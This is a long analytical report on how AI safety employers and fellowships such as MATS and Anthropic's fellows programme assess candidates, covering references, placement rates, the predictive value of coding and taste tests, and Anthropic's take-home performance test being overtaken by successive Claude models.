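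However, the field can be worse off. Supervisors start out as juniors, and an employer who trains a junior bears the whole cost, though another employer may later hire that person. If every organisation waits for people who need no training, the shortage of supervisors will continue.

Some posts stay empty for reasons other than scarce supervision. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had enough senior staff to grow, but that internal headcount limits stopped them. AI companies also have jobs that a fellowship can hardly prepare anyone for. Building a safety method into a commercial model without making the model worse at coding or following instructions takes years of software experience, and the companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ.

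The fourth step has the weakest support. The interviewees believe that references from trusted colleagues are the best evidence available, but none of these interview studies compares references with later performance. Employers who hire only people with strong references can't make that comparison themselves.

### What makes a reference calibrated

A calibrated reference comes from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knows. Employers usually don't know the standards behind an ordinary academic reference. As one of Teichman's interviewees put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

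Suppose that 20 out of 100 junior researchers can work independently. A professor writes glowing letters for all 20 and for 72 of the other 80. A candidate with one of these 92 letters has a 22% chance of being able to work independently (20/92), barely more than the 20% an employer would have assumed before reading the letter. Suppose a mentor in AI safety strongly recommends 16 of the 20 and only 8 of the others. A recommendation from this mentor raises the chance to 67% (16/24).

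An employer can only interpret a reference if they know how freely its writer gives praise. A strict professor's letter may contain as much information as the mentor's, but an employer who has never hired that professor's students can't tell whether the professor is strict or generous. The village moneylenders in Akerlof's paper had the same problem with strangers.

When employers rely on references from people whose standards they know, candidates who have never met an established safety researcher start far behind, whatever their ability. A mentor's mistakes also spread, because several employers may rely on the same mentor's opinion. A mentor who thinks only one kind of research is worthwhile may give a poor reference to someone who is good at another kind.

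Teichman recommends that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication, independence and other qualities. This would make it easier to compare candidates who had different mentors. But mentors may like their fellows and want them to find jobs, and a programme looks better when its fellows are hired. If employers relied on the evaluations, mentors would have a reason to mark generously, and the evaluations could become as uninformative as the professor's letters. Programmes could guard against this by showing employers how each mentor had marked all their previous fellows.

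### Longer observation and shorter trials

Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted to observe candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship, while others suggested trials of only four weeks.

The argument for observing fellows longer is that three months may not show whether they can work independently. A mentor often suggests the question, points out mistakes and decides when to change direction, so a fellow can produce an impressive paper by following good advice quickly. To see whether the fellow could have managed alone, an employer would want to watch them choose a second project and notice for themselves when something goes wrong.

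Four weeks are enough to see whether someone learns a team's code quickly, communicates well and gets on with colleagues. An employer who used the time only to assess people, without expecting useful research from them, could see four to five times as many candidates. That estimate is plausible because MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so three fellows use each desk in a year, while up to 13 people could use it for four weeks each.

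But the field is short of senior researchers' time, not desks. If each new person takes a senior researcher a week to introduce and assess, 13 four-week trials would use a quarter of that researcher's year. Such trials therefore help only if they need much less supervision per person than a fellowship does. They also suit students and people with savings better than people with jobs, who may have to resign before they know the result.

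Some programmes already give mentors longer to observe fellows by funding an extra period. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, funds strong projects for up to six more months, and accepted about 90% of the extensions in its last cohort. MATS reports that it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts. Since most applicants get an extension, an employer can infer little from it about how a fellow compares with the others, and the useful evidence is what the mentor learns during the extra months.

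How long an employer needs to assess a researcher may also depend on the researcher's type. yams and colleagues thought employers could recognise Iterators fairly easily, from how much good work they had already produced and how fast they completed coding tests. A few interviewees trusted tests of general intelligence or programming to identify Connectors, but most thought several experts would have to talk with the person over a period of weeks. If employers are right that they will soon need more Connectors, who are the hardest to assess, they will probably rely on references even more.

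### What applying costs

Fellowships are hard to get into. Pivotal says that programmes like it accept 1% to 5% of applicants, and that it accepts about 3%. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made offers to about 120 of them, or 5.5%. These rates depend on who counts as an applicant. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of people who started an application, but about 7% of those who completed every stage.

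Someone who applied to ten fellowships with a 3% chance at each would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were unrelated. In practice the decisions are related because programmes look for similar things, so some people receive several offers and many receive none.

A student who blogs as yeedrag recorded the time spent on applications to seven programmes. The application to MATS took 22 hours:

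- 4 hours on the general form
- 13 hours on questions from individual mentors
- 2 hours on a coding test
- 3 hours on a research proposal for a mentor who had noticed the application

Seven applications took yeedrag about 60 hours and led to three offers. MATS rejected yeedrag's application. The offers came from Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley; ERA, which yeedrag believed had accepted about 1% of applicants; and SPAR, a part-time online programme with an acceptance rate of around 18%. SPAR had at first rejected yeedrag by mistake, and corrected this after two mentors asked what had happened.

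Astra shares references and coding-test scores with MATS. One applicant, with the same two referees and the same perfect score at both, was rejected by one programme and received an offer from the other. Astra also set a five-hour research exercise, about seven hours of written tests and an interview, so the two did not decide on the same evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that these two programmes look alike but may want different people, and that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each.

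The two referees were a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had worked with yeedrag on a subject outside AI safety. If this case is typical, newcomers can enter a fellowship without a calibrated reference and get one during it. But one successful applicant's diary can't show how common this is.

Applicants as a group spend considerable time applying. With an acceptance rate of 3%, about 33 people apply for each place. Pivotal has shortened its main form to less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Even if everybody applied to only two mentors, the forms would take applicants 50 to 65 hours in total for each place, almost all of it spent by people who are rejected. Those who get further also spend time on video interviews and work tasks.

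For this reason, some people in the field tell newcomers who have had many rejections to stop applying and start working. They suggest choosing a risk to reduce, finding the people already working on it, and offering them specific help for free. They argue that newcomers get better at the job by doing useful work, and that applying mainly teaches them to write applications. The work also lets somebody in the field see what they can do. By Teichman's explanation, this earns them a calibrated reference without first being selected for a fellowship.

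The main objection to volunteering is that many people, such as those with children or student debt, can't afford to work unpaid for months. They may also come under pressure to give up a job to show commitment. Others replied that a few hours a week alongside paid work are enough to start. The advice to volunteer also suits some kinds of work better than others. A volunteer can easily fix an organisation's website, but somebody who starts lobbying politicians without contacts or experience could do harm.

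There is no good evidence on whether volunteering leads to paid work. People who found a job this way recommend it, but Marais volunteered for two organisations and had no paid contract after six months. A fair test would follow two similar groups of rejected applicants, one that kept applying and one that volunteered, and count how many in each group had paid work a year later.

### What job placement figures show

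Fellowships often cite their fellows' later careers as evidence of success. When MATS advertised its ninth cohort, it reported that 80% of the alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. Its notice for summer 2026 gives about the same percentages for all alumni.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and also arrived at about 80%. He warns that this figure is rough, because he worked quickly with AI tools, had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged the cases by eye. He may also have missed people who left the field, if they are less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

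The yearly number of fellows may count some people twice, because some do more than one fellowship. In Clay's sample, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done one afterwards. Even if all the repeat fellows had done both in the same year, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 would still be about 1,650 to 2,060 different people. Double counting therefore probably does not explain why there seem to be more fellows than new posts, although Clay's figures could be too low if fellows left less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

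People in the field may also disagree about what counts as success. Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some would see this work as useful experience, and others as adding to the danger.

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, so it observes the candidates directly. It planned the pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. According to its latest announcement, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, working for four months on questions that Anthropic's researchers propose. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time.

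This is the clearest case of a fellowship working as an audition. If 150 of the fellows have finished, 35% would be just over 50 hires, which is a lot compared with the 100 or so research posts Anthropic advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board in three years. The 35% can't be compared with MATS's 80%, which covers the whole field. It also doesn't mean Anthropic turned down the other 65%, since some may have gone back to a degree or preferred another employer. To show that the audition works better than ordinary hiring, Anthropic would have to compare how former fellows and other recruits later perform.

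A high placement rate does not show that a programme made a difference. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows are working in the field two years later. With that same 80% placement rate, the programme added 10 people if 70 of them would have found such work anyway, but 60 if only 20 would have. Clay's dataset does not show how many would have found such work anyway. He called this the most valuable question the dataset leaves open, and did not know how to answer it.

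A high placement rate also doesn't show that the programme chose its fellows well. If employers trust the name of a fellowship, they may hire its fellows without looking much further. A well-known programme could then pick its fellows at random from all reasonable applicants and still place most of them in jobs.

The fellows may also have learned little. yams and colleagues openly say that much of what MATS achieves comes from choosing the right people. It takes years to learn to contribute to the field, and the research phase lasted 10 weeks, so MATS found it more reliable to pick people who were already 90% of the way there. Such people would often do well later even if the 10 weeks taught them nothing.

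MATS surveyed former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. When it asked how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was greater research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV received 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a reference from their mentor 21. These last three, with 75 mentions in total, help a person get hired without making them better at research. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, and it is hard for anyone to know what they would have achieved without the programme.

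Fellowships could measure their effect because many of their admissions decisions are close. Suppose a programme has 30 places left and 60 applicants it considers equally good. It could choose 30 by lot and follow all 60 for two years. If 80% of the fellows and 70% of the others ended up working in the field, the programme would have added about three people to the field.

That comparison would still combine the effects of teaching, contacts and a good name. To isolate the effect of teaching, the programme could ask people from both groups to do the same small research project two years later, and have experienced researchers mark the results without knowing who had been a fellow.

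## What one fellowship's admissions data show about its tests

Applicants who don't know any established safety researchers can still take a test. The most detailed public figures on whether such tests find people who go on to do good work are in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May that covers five cohorts of MATS applicants.

These figures need more caution than most. The collection is unsigned, has not been peer-reviewed and is hosted at a bare web address instead of on MATS's own site. Its author had access to individual applications and mentors' evaluations and recommends changes for the next cohort, so it is probably an internal document. One of the 31 analyses, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mentions an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests Claude did part of the work.

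Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them. The overview puts about 600 people in the last stage of selection, while the detailed count is 804. According to another summary, mentors shortlisted 60% to 70% of the top tenth of applicants. That would be at least 30% of the top fifth, but the table shows only 29%. The tables are the better guide, but an outsider can't check them against the original records.

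MATS has published much less. Its *Summer 2026* page confirms that it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors and selected people in several stages. MATS tells applicants on its autumn 2026 page that its standardised tests measure the skills "most predictive of success" for certain tracks, but gives no figures to support this. The unsigned tables give reason to doubt this claim, at least for MATS's earlier tests.

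### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Summer 2026 was the first time MATS reviewed all applications centrally before mentors saw them. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | What decided it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | A language model's check for a minimum standard | 1,991 |
| Reached the last stage | Mainly a composite score | 804 |
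| Shortlisted | Mentors' own reviews, work tests and interviews | 189 |
| Received an offer | Position on the mentors' lists | 126 |

The other 63 people on the shortlists went on a waiting list. Three quarters of all applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, and the composite score was designed for them. A language model graded each applicant's materials, and MATS combined the grades into this score, which runs from 0 to 4. Research skills count for 50%, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Within technical skills, machine learning engineering counts for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%.

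MATS also multiplied the research grade by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field neighbouring the work they applied for, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Suppose an applicant has grades of 3 for research, 3 for machine learning, 2 for software, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. The technical part is then 2.9. The composite is 2.8 if the research was directly relevant and 2.2 if it was in a distant field.

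Among all empirical applicants, the composite predicted shortlisting with an AUC of 0.82. That figure is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide which applications mentors would see. Among applicants who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.68. The composite was most useful for identifying applicants mentors would not want, since mentors hardly ever shortlisted anyone whose composite score was in the bottom deciles at that stage.

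According to *MATS fellow selection*, mentors who study the inner workings of models gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those who work on supervising AI systems put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. A single composite score is therefore a compromise between the two groups' priorities.

All these figures measure agreement between MATS's scores and its mentors' choices. Nobody had yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when the analysis appeared, so only data from earlier cohorts can show whether any score predicted how well fellows performed.

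### The coding test

Applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same coding test, made by the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether MATS admitted them and with how mentors later rated those who became fellows.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with rating |
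|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8th | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9th | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

In all three cohorts, admitted applicants tended to have higher coding scores than rejected ones. But fellows with higher coding scores received no better ratings than other fellows. The author calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

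The first half of the paradox has a simple explanation. The test was part of the selection process in all three cohorts, so the people choosing fellows probably looked at the scores. The author also gave applicants who had cheated a score of zero. MATS presumably rejected most of them for cheating, so counting them as the worst coders makes the test look better at identifying the people MATS wanted.

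Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a rough 95% interval from −0.23 to +0.05. The pooled figure and the calculations in the next part are simple arithmetic on tables in the MATS analysis and do not appear in the analysis itself.

### Could selection be hiding a good test?

The main objection to the result is range restriction. A reader of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a post reporting a similar result for a student fellowship, explained the objection with basketball. Height has little to do with pay among professional players, because short players have to be exceptional at something else to become professionals. Teams are still right to look for tall people. Similarly, weak coders who get into MATS probably have other strengths, which may earn them the same mentor ratings as strong coders.

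A worked example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose performance is the sum of the skill that the test measures, another quality that it doesn't, and noise. Skill and quality are unrelated among applicants and each have a variance of 1, while the noise has a variance of 2. The total variance is 4, so the correlation between skill and performance among all applicants is 1/√4, or 0.50, which would make it an unusually good test.

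Now suppose MATS admits the 10% of applicants with the highest sum of skill and quality.

1. The top tenth of a bell curve keeps only about 17% of the original variance, so the variance of the sum falls from 2 to 0.338.
2. Half of that remaining variance is shared between skill and performance, so their covariance falls from 1 to 0.169.
3. The variance of skill alone falls only to 0.585, because the admitted group includes both strong coders with less of the other quality and weak coders with more of it. The variance of performance falls to 2.338.
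4. The correlation among those admitted is 0.169/√(0.585 × 2.338), or about 0.14.

An employer who looked only at the people it had admitted would think this excellent test was close to useless. But 0.14 is still above 0.05, the top of the interval for MATS's coding test, so selection this strict would not be enough to reduce a correlation of 0.50 to within that interval.

The example also exaggerates how much the coding test mattered for admission. If MATS had given coding skill as much weight as everything else combined, the AUC for admission would have been about 0.87, but the real average was 0.73. The last column below repeats the calculation with just enough weight on skill to produce an AUC of 0.73.

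| Correlation among all applicants | Correlation among fellows, if skill counts for half | Correlation among fellows, if skill counts as much as the real AUC suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

With the lower weight, even a test with a correlation of 0.20 among applicants should have had a correlation of about 0.12 among fellows, which is above the interval. With the higher weight, a test that weak could have gone unnoticed. Selection may therefore have obscured the correlation for a slightly useful test, but is unlikely to have done so for a strong one.

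This conclusion relies on an example that assumes skill and the other quality are unrelated, matter equally for performance and follow bell curves. Selection could hide more of the coding test's link to performance if MATS were extremely good at judging everything the test misses. If MATS's overall judgement of applicants had a correlation of 0.9 with their later performance, a coding test with a correlation of 0.33 among applicants would show only about 0.03 among fellows. However, no hiring method in the earlier table comes close to 0.9.

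The calculation also assumes that all mentors rate to the same standard. If mentors who need strong coders are stricter, that alone would lower the correlation. Between a quarter and a third of the fellows with ratings had no coding score, so the result may not apply to them.

The data show some sign of the trade-off described in the objection. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to MATS's mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. This may be because MATS admitted strong coders without much evidence of commitment and committed people without much coding ability. Or strong coders may be less committed in general, for example because more of them apply mainly to further their careers.

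MATS could reduce the problem by having everyone take the test and hiding the scores from mentors for one cohort. Mentors would still see other evidence of coding ability, such as past projects, but the scores would no longer affect who got in. A study of about 85 fellows would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and one cohort is now larger than that.

### Are mentors' ratings a good yardstick?

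A test can also appear to fail because mentors' ratings are a poor measure of performance. Mentors rate each fellow on four things: skill in their research area, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that the strongest common pattern in these ratings accounted for 60% to 69% of their variation in four cohorts. It would account for about 25% if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. The observed range corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two of the ratings.

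The author interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every rating. That is plausible, but the fellows who are best at research may also know more about AI safety. Ratings from one mentor can't distinguish the two explanations. If a second person who had worked with the fellow rated them separately, a halo effect would lead the two raters to disagree about the fellow while each gave similar marks on all four questions.

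During the programme, fellows write a research plan, which reviewers grade. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentors' ratings in the seventh to ninth cohorts. The grades also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. The paper concludes that mentors' ratings are the better measure, but the data show only that the two measures give different results, and either or both could be unreliable.

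Mentors' opinions still matter because employers rely on them when hiring. A test that doesn't predict these opinions does little to identify fellows who will leave with a strong reference. Whether it would help identify people who do valuable research five years later is unknown.

Ratings are also a weak guide to whether MATS is getting better at selection. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the sixth to ninth cohorts. A MATS staff member wrote in an online discussion that mentors' ratings had consistently increased, but the average fell in the eighth cohort.

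MATS added some central review in its ninth cohort, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in the eighth cohort to 40% in the ninth. Chance would not usually produce a rise that large, so the analysis may be too pessimistic in finding no clear improvement. However, the mentors were not all the same, and the overall rating had to be calculated differently for the ninth cohort.

### What the rest of the application predicted

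*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines applicants' coding test scores with their education, experience and, in the eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and motivation. Together these explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The text beside the paper's table gives the share as less than 25%, which is true only of the seventh cohort.

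Even these figures are probably too high, because with at least seven measures and only 55 to 67 fellows, some measures will fit the ratings by luck. Seven useless measures would explain around 11% to 13% of the variation in groups of this size. A standard correction for this lowers the three figures to roughly 2%, 26% and 15%. No single measure was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

This is less discouraging than the author suggests. A structured interview, the best method in the earlier table, has a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, so it explains about 18% of the variation. An application that explained 15% to 26% would be normal by that standard, and range restriction affects these figures too. But the author is probably right that an application can't reliably rank the strongest candidates against one another.

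A separate comparison uses a test that MATS did not design. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly supervise one group of MATS fellows and choose them partly with a five-hour take-home exercise in research engineering. In summer 2026, 87 applicants completed it. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.05 between the applicants' composite scores and their exercise results, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.26. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at +0.15, but its interval also included zero.

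Range restriction is a much stronger objection here than for the coding test, because everyone who took the exercise had already passed the composite threshold and then been picked by the two companies from several hundred people. There is also no evidence yet that the exercise predicts research performance, so a low correlation could be due to flaws in either score. The companies clearly relied on the exercise, since the six people who received offers averaged 31.8 and the 80 they turned down afterwards averaged 22.2.

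MATS has also tried to test research taste, which is closer to what many mentors say they want. In the summer 2026 test, applicants read a fictional research scenario and evaluated where the research should go next. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took the test. Mentors shortlisted 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's for the same people.

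Scores on the taste test and the composite were almost unrelated, so using both might help. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the taste score raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the uncertainty is large enough that the real gain could be zero. Adding the coding score raised it by only 0.01. Like the composite's results, these figures measure how well the scores predict whom mentors chose. Ratings for the summer fellows, once available, may show that the taste test has the same problem as the coding test.

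MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the taste test. They averaged 64.2 points, while the highest-scoring group of other applicants averaged 64.4. AI tools apparently let people match the best applicants on a test of judgement. Mentors shortlisted three of the 24 anyway. The other applicants may also include people whose misuse MATS didn't notice.

Employers say they trust references more than any other signal. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* provides a small test of this by comparing mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in the ninth cohort with where the fellows' referees worked. Fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, and the others averaged 7.31. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one.

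This fits the idea that references from within the field are more useful to MATS than ordinary academic ones. But the nine fellows with an academic referee in another science or technical subject averaged 7.90, the highest of any group. The difference for AI safety referees is small enough to be chance, and with seven types of referee, one or two gaps as large as the one for AI and machine learning academics are not surprising. The comparison also leaves out what the referees wrote. Once the author took reviewers' scores into account, having a referee in AI safety explained nothing further about a fellow's rating. A proper test would compare how strongly each referee recommended the fellow with how well the fellow later did.

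### Other jobs and two student fellowships

A timed coding test is a partial work sample for a research engineer, so it is reasonable to expect a result roughly similar to the 0.33 that Sackett and colleagues give for work samples in other jobs. The MATS result is lower, even after a generous allowance for selection. Part of the gap arises because the estimates for other jobs, unlike the MATS figures, are corrected for unreliable supervisor ratings.

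Psychologists still disagree about how much of a weak correlation to attribute to selection. Critics argue that Sackett and colleagues' new estimates correct too little for range restriction and that it is too early to downgrade tests of mental ability. Most of the studies in that dispute tested staff already hired by other means. MATS, however, used its coding test to choose the fellows, so some correction is clearly needed.

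The closest comparison from a similar community is a student-run discussion course at Yale on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Applicants had to fill in a form, do some reading and attend an interview. The organisers scored each applicant and admitted about 15 people at a time. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside noticed that several people who had barely got in became very active in the group, so they compared the interview scores of four cohorts with how involved the fellows later became.

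*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 for four cohorts. Each cohort had at most 17 fellows, so the intervals are very wide. The one for spring 2019 runs from −0.75 to 0.50. The pooled correlation, estimated from the four intervals, is about −0.04, and the data are consistent with anything from about −0.36 to +0.30. A critic in the comments was therefore right that the interview might still have been quite good.

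McCurdy and Woodside answered the range restriction objection by pointing to their spring cohorts, in which they had admitted most of the 22 people they interviewed. They also argued that the burden of proof was on keeping interviews, since these took a lot of time and could introduce bias. They had found no evidence in favour of interviews in two years of data, so they decided to admit everyone above a basic standard. This saves work and makes the next analysis a better test, because it can include people they would previously have rejected.

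Organisers of a similar course at the London School of Economics then checked their own scores. The total application score predicted how well fellows contributed to discussions, but not how involved they became. Applicants with high marks for open-mindedness and commitment later became less involved than others, a pattern the total score had hidden. The organisers thought the small sample was the most likely explanation, and a few odd results are to be expected when so many parts of the score are compared.

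Neither study shows that tests for alignment work fail, because involvement in a student group is very different from research ability. But they do show that a total score can hide parts that correlate with the outcome in opposite directions, and MATS's composite may have the same problem. Among the people who took the external exercise, the software engineering grade correlated with the result at +0.15 and the mathematics grade at −0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but a higher grade in either subject raises the composite.

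### What MATS did next

MATS still uses a coding test, but has changed it. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant for autumn 2026 describes a 90-minute test that was mostly about writing good evaluations of a language model's answers. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores others had posted online, but still received an offer from one of nine groups of mentors. The applicant had the impression that they got an interview mainly because of a written research proposal. This is only one case, but it suggests that a low score no longer rules people out.

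For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asks all applicants to take a 20-minute reasoning test with questions on numbers, probability and space. Those who reach the second stage of the empirical track may also have to take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. If as many people take it as had coding scores in the ninth cohort, they will spend 2,800 to 4,600 hours on it in total. Mentors' ratings of the autumn and winter fellows will provide the first chance to check whether the new tests predict performance any better than the old one did.

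## A take-home test that the employer's own models overtook

A coding test can stop working when AI models learn to pass it. Anthropic has twice had to replace its take-home test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the chips used for AI. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes how he built it and how successive versions of Claude caught up.

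The test measures engineering rather than alignment research. It is still relevant to alignment hiring because many alignment jobs involve a lot of engineering, and because AI laboratories rarely explain publicly how they built a work-sample test and how it lost its value.

### The task

In November 2023, Anthropic was buying many more chips and did not have enough performance engineers to make good use of them. Hume asked on Twitter for people to get in touch, and his colleagues could not interview all the promising candidates who replied. He spent two weeks designing a test to choose among them.

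He wrote a program that simulates an imaginary AI chip. Candidates receive code that runs correctly but slowly on this chip, and they rewrite it to run faster. Their score is the number of clock cycles, or steps, the chip takes to finish, so a lower score is better.

The original code does one operation at a time on a chip that can do many at once. Suppose a program must add 1 to each of 800 numbers. Doing this one number at a time takes 800 cycles. If each instruction handles eight numbers, it takes 100 cycles, and if the chip also carries out two such instructions per cycle, it takes 50. In practice the gains are smaller, because the chip has to fetch the numbers from memory and some steps must wait for the results of others. Much of the skill is in arranging the work to keep most of the chip busy.

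Hume had several rules for the design:

- The test should resemble the job. Candidates had four hours, worked in their own editor with nobody watching, and could use AI tools.
- The result should not depend on one clever idea. Candidates had many chances to improve the code, and even the strongest could not finish everything, so scores were widely spread.
- Candidates should not need specialist knowledge. Most performance engineers had never worked on AI, so he chose a task that did not look like AI code.
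- People should enjoy it. Many kept going after the four hours were up.

### How good is the evidence that it worked?

About 1,000 candidates took the test over a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of people, including most of its performance engineering team. One early candidate scored far higher than everybody else. Soon after he joined, he found a way around a software fault that was blocking a model launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Hume says their scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them.

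If this is right, the test identified strong people whom nobody in the field had worked with, which references can't do. But the evidence is the designer's own account, and he doesn't report how well scores correlated with later performance. His examples are all people who scored well and got the job. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates would have made excellent engineers, an employer who hired 50 at random would still get about ten excellent ones and could tell similar stories about them.

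Anthropic could check this by comparing its engineers' scores with their performance reviews, but the answer would be imprecise. With 50 engineers, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with anything from about 0.02 to 0.53, before any correction for range restriction.

### How Claude caught up

When candidates can use AI, anyone can hand the task to a model and get at least the model's score. Suppose 100 people take a test and the employer wants the best five. If the model would rank in the middle, the weaker half can all match its score, but the test still ranks the stronger half. If the model would rank just below the top five, the employer can still find them. If the model matches the best candidate, everyone can get the top score, so the test no longer distinguishes anybody. A test can therefore remain useful while models overtake most candidates, then fail when one more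 model is released.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates who took the four-hour version would have scored higher by leaving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every solution that people had produced in four hours.

The task had much more depth than anyone could explore in that time, so he looked for the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version there. He also added features to the chip, and he cut the time to two hours because candidates took weeks to find a free half-day. The new version relied more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

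It lasted several months. An unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped where most people do, apparently at a limit set by the speed of the chip's memory. When Hume told the model how low a score was possible, it found a trick to get past the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

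Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, made the stronger claim that the model had beaten every human candidate within the two-hour limit. VentureBeat reported that this result came from running several attempts and keeping the best one. Whether the model matched or beat the best human score hardly matters for hiring, because a candidate who matched it would pass easily.

### What the scores compare

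Anthropic has published the original test so that anyone can try it without a time limit. The published version starts from the slowest code, which takes 147,734 cycles, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Candidates for the two-hour version started from code about eight times faster, at 18,532 cycles, according to Anthropic's notes accompanying the published test.

| Clock cycles | How the score came about |
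|---|---|
| 18,532 | Starting code in the two-hour test |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4, many hours with extra computing power |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session; about equal to the best human in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing power |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing power |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8, one three-hour attempt |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved set-up |
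| 999 | Claude Fable 5, one four-hour attempt |

The scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from a public leaderboard. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* warns that each comes from a single run that others may not be able to repeat. These models had more than two hours, and the test had been public for some time, so their training data may have included other people's solutions.

The table's only human score is the best achieved in two hours. Hume wrote in January 2026 that the fastest human solution without a time limit was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, but he gave no figure, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has overtaken that solution too.

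Candidates don't need Anthropic's models or much money to get a good score. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to reach 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for roughly $3, which is slightly better than Opus 4's result after many hours.

### Ban AI, raise the bar or make the task stranger

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and it would also make the test less like the job, where engineers use Claude all day.

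An experiment by Interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews, shows how hard it can be to catch cheating even when an interviewer is present. The company told candidates to cheat with ChatGPT and did not warn the interviewers. In IT Brew's *Aline Lerner on why job coding tests have gotten so onerous* (2024), the company's founder says that no interviewer noticed. About 70% of the cheating candidates passed when the questions came from a well-known practice site, with or without small changes, compared with 53% of candidates normally. About 23% passed when the interviewer had written a completely new question. New questions were a good defence against the ChatGPT of that time, but both versions of Anthropic's take-home test were also original, and Anthropic's own models still overtook them.

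Others suggested allowing AI and passing only people who did much better than Claude alone. This looks closer to the job, but it doesn't work well in a two-hour test. People spend about half of that time reading the code before they change anything, and by then Claude has already changed it. Hume feared that a candidate's best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

A longer test would give people time to catch up, since they still had an advantage over the models when time was unlimited. But Anthropic had already cut the test from four hours to two because the longer version caused delays, and a test lasting several days would exclude many people who have jobs or children.

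That left a different task, and Hume first chose a problem he had found difficult at work: rearranging data on a chip without causing memory delays. Claude helped him build the test in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then found a way to avoid rearranging the data. He changed the problem to rule that out, but Claude still solved it once he gave it more time to think. He concluded that Claude had learned from plenty of examples, because engineers had struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip.

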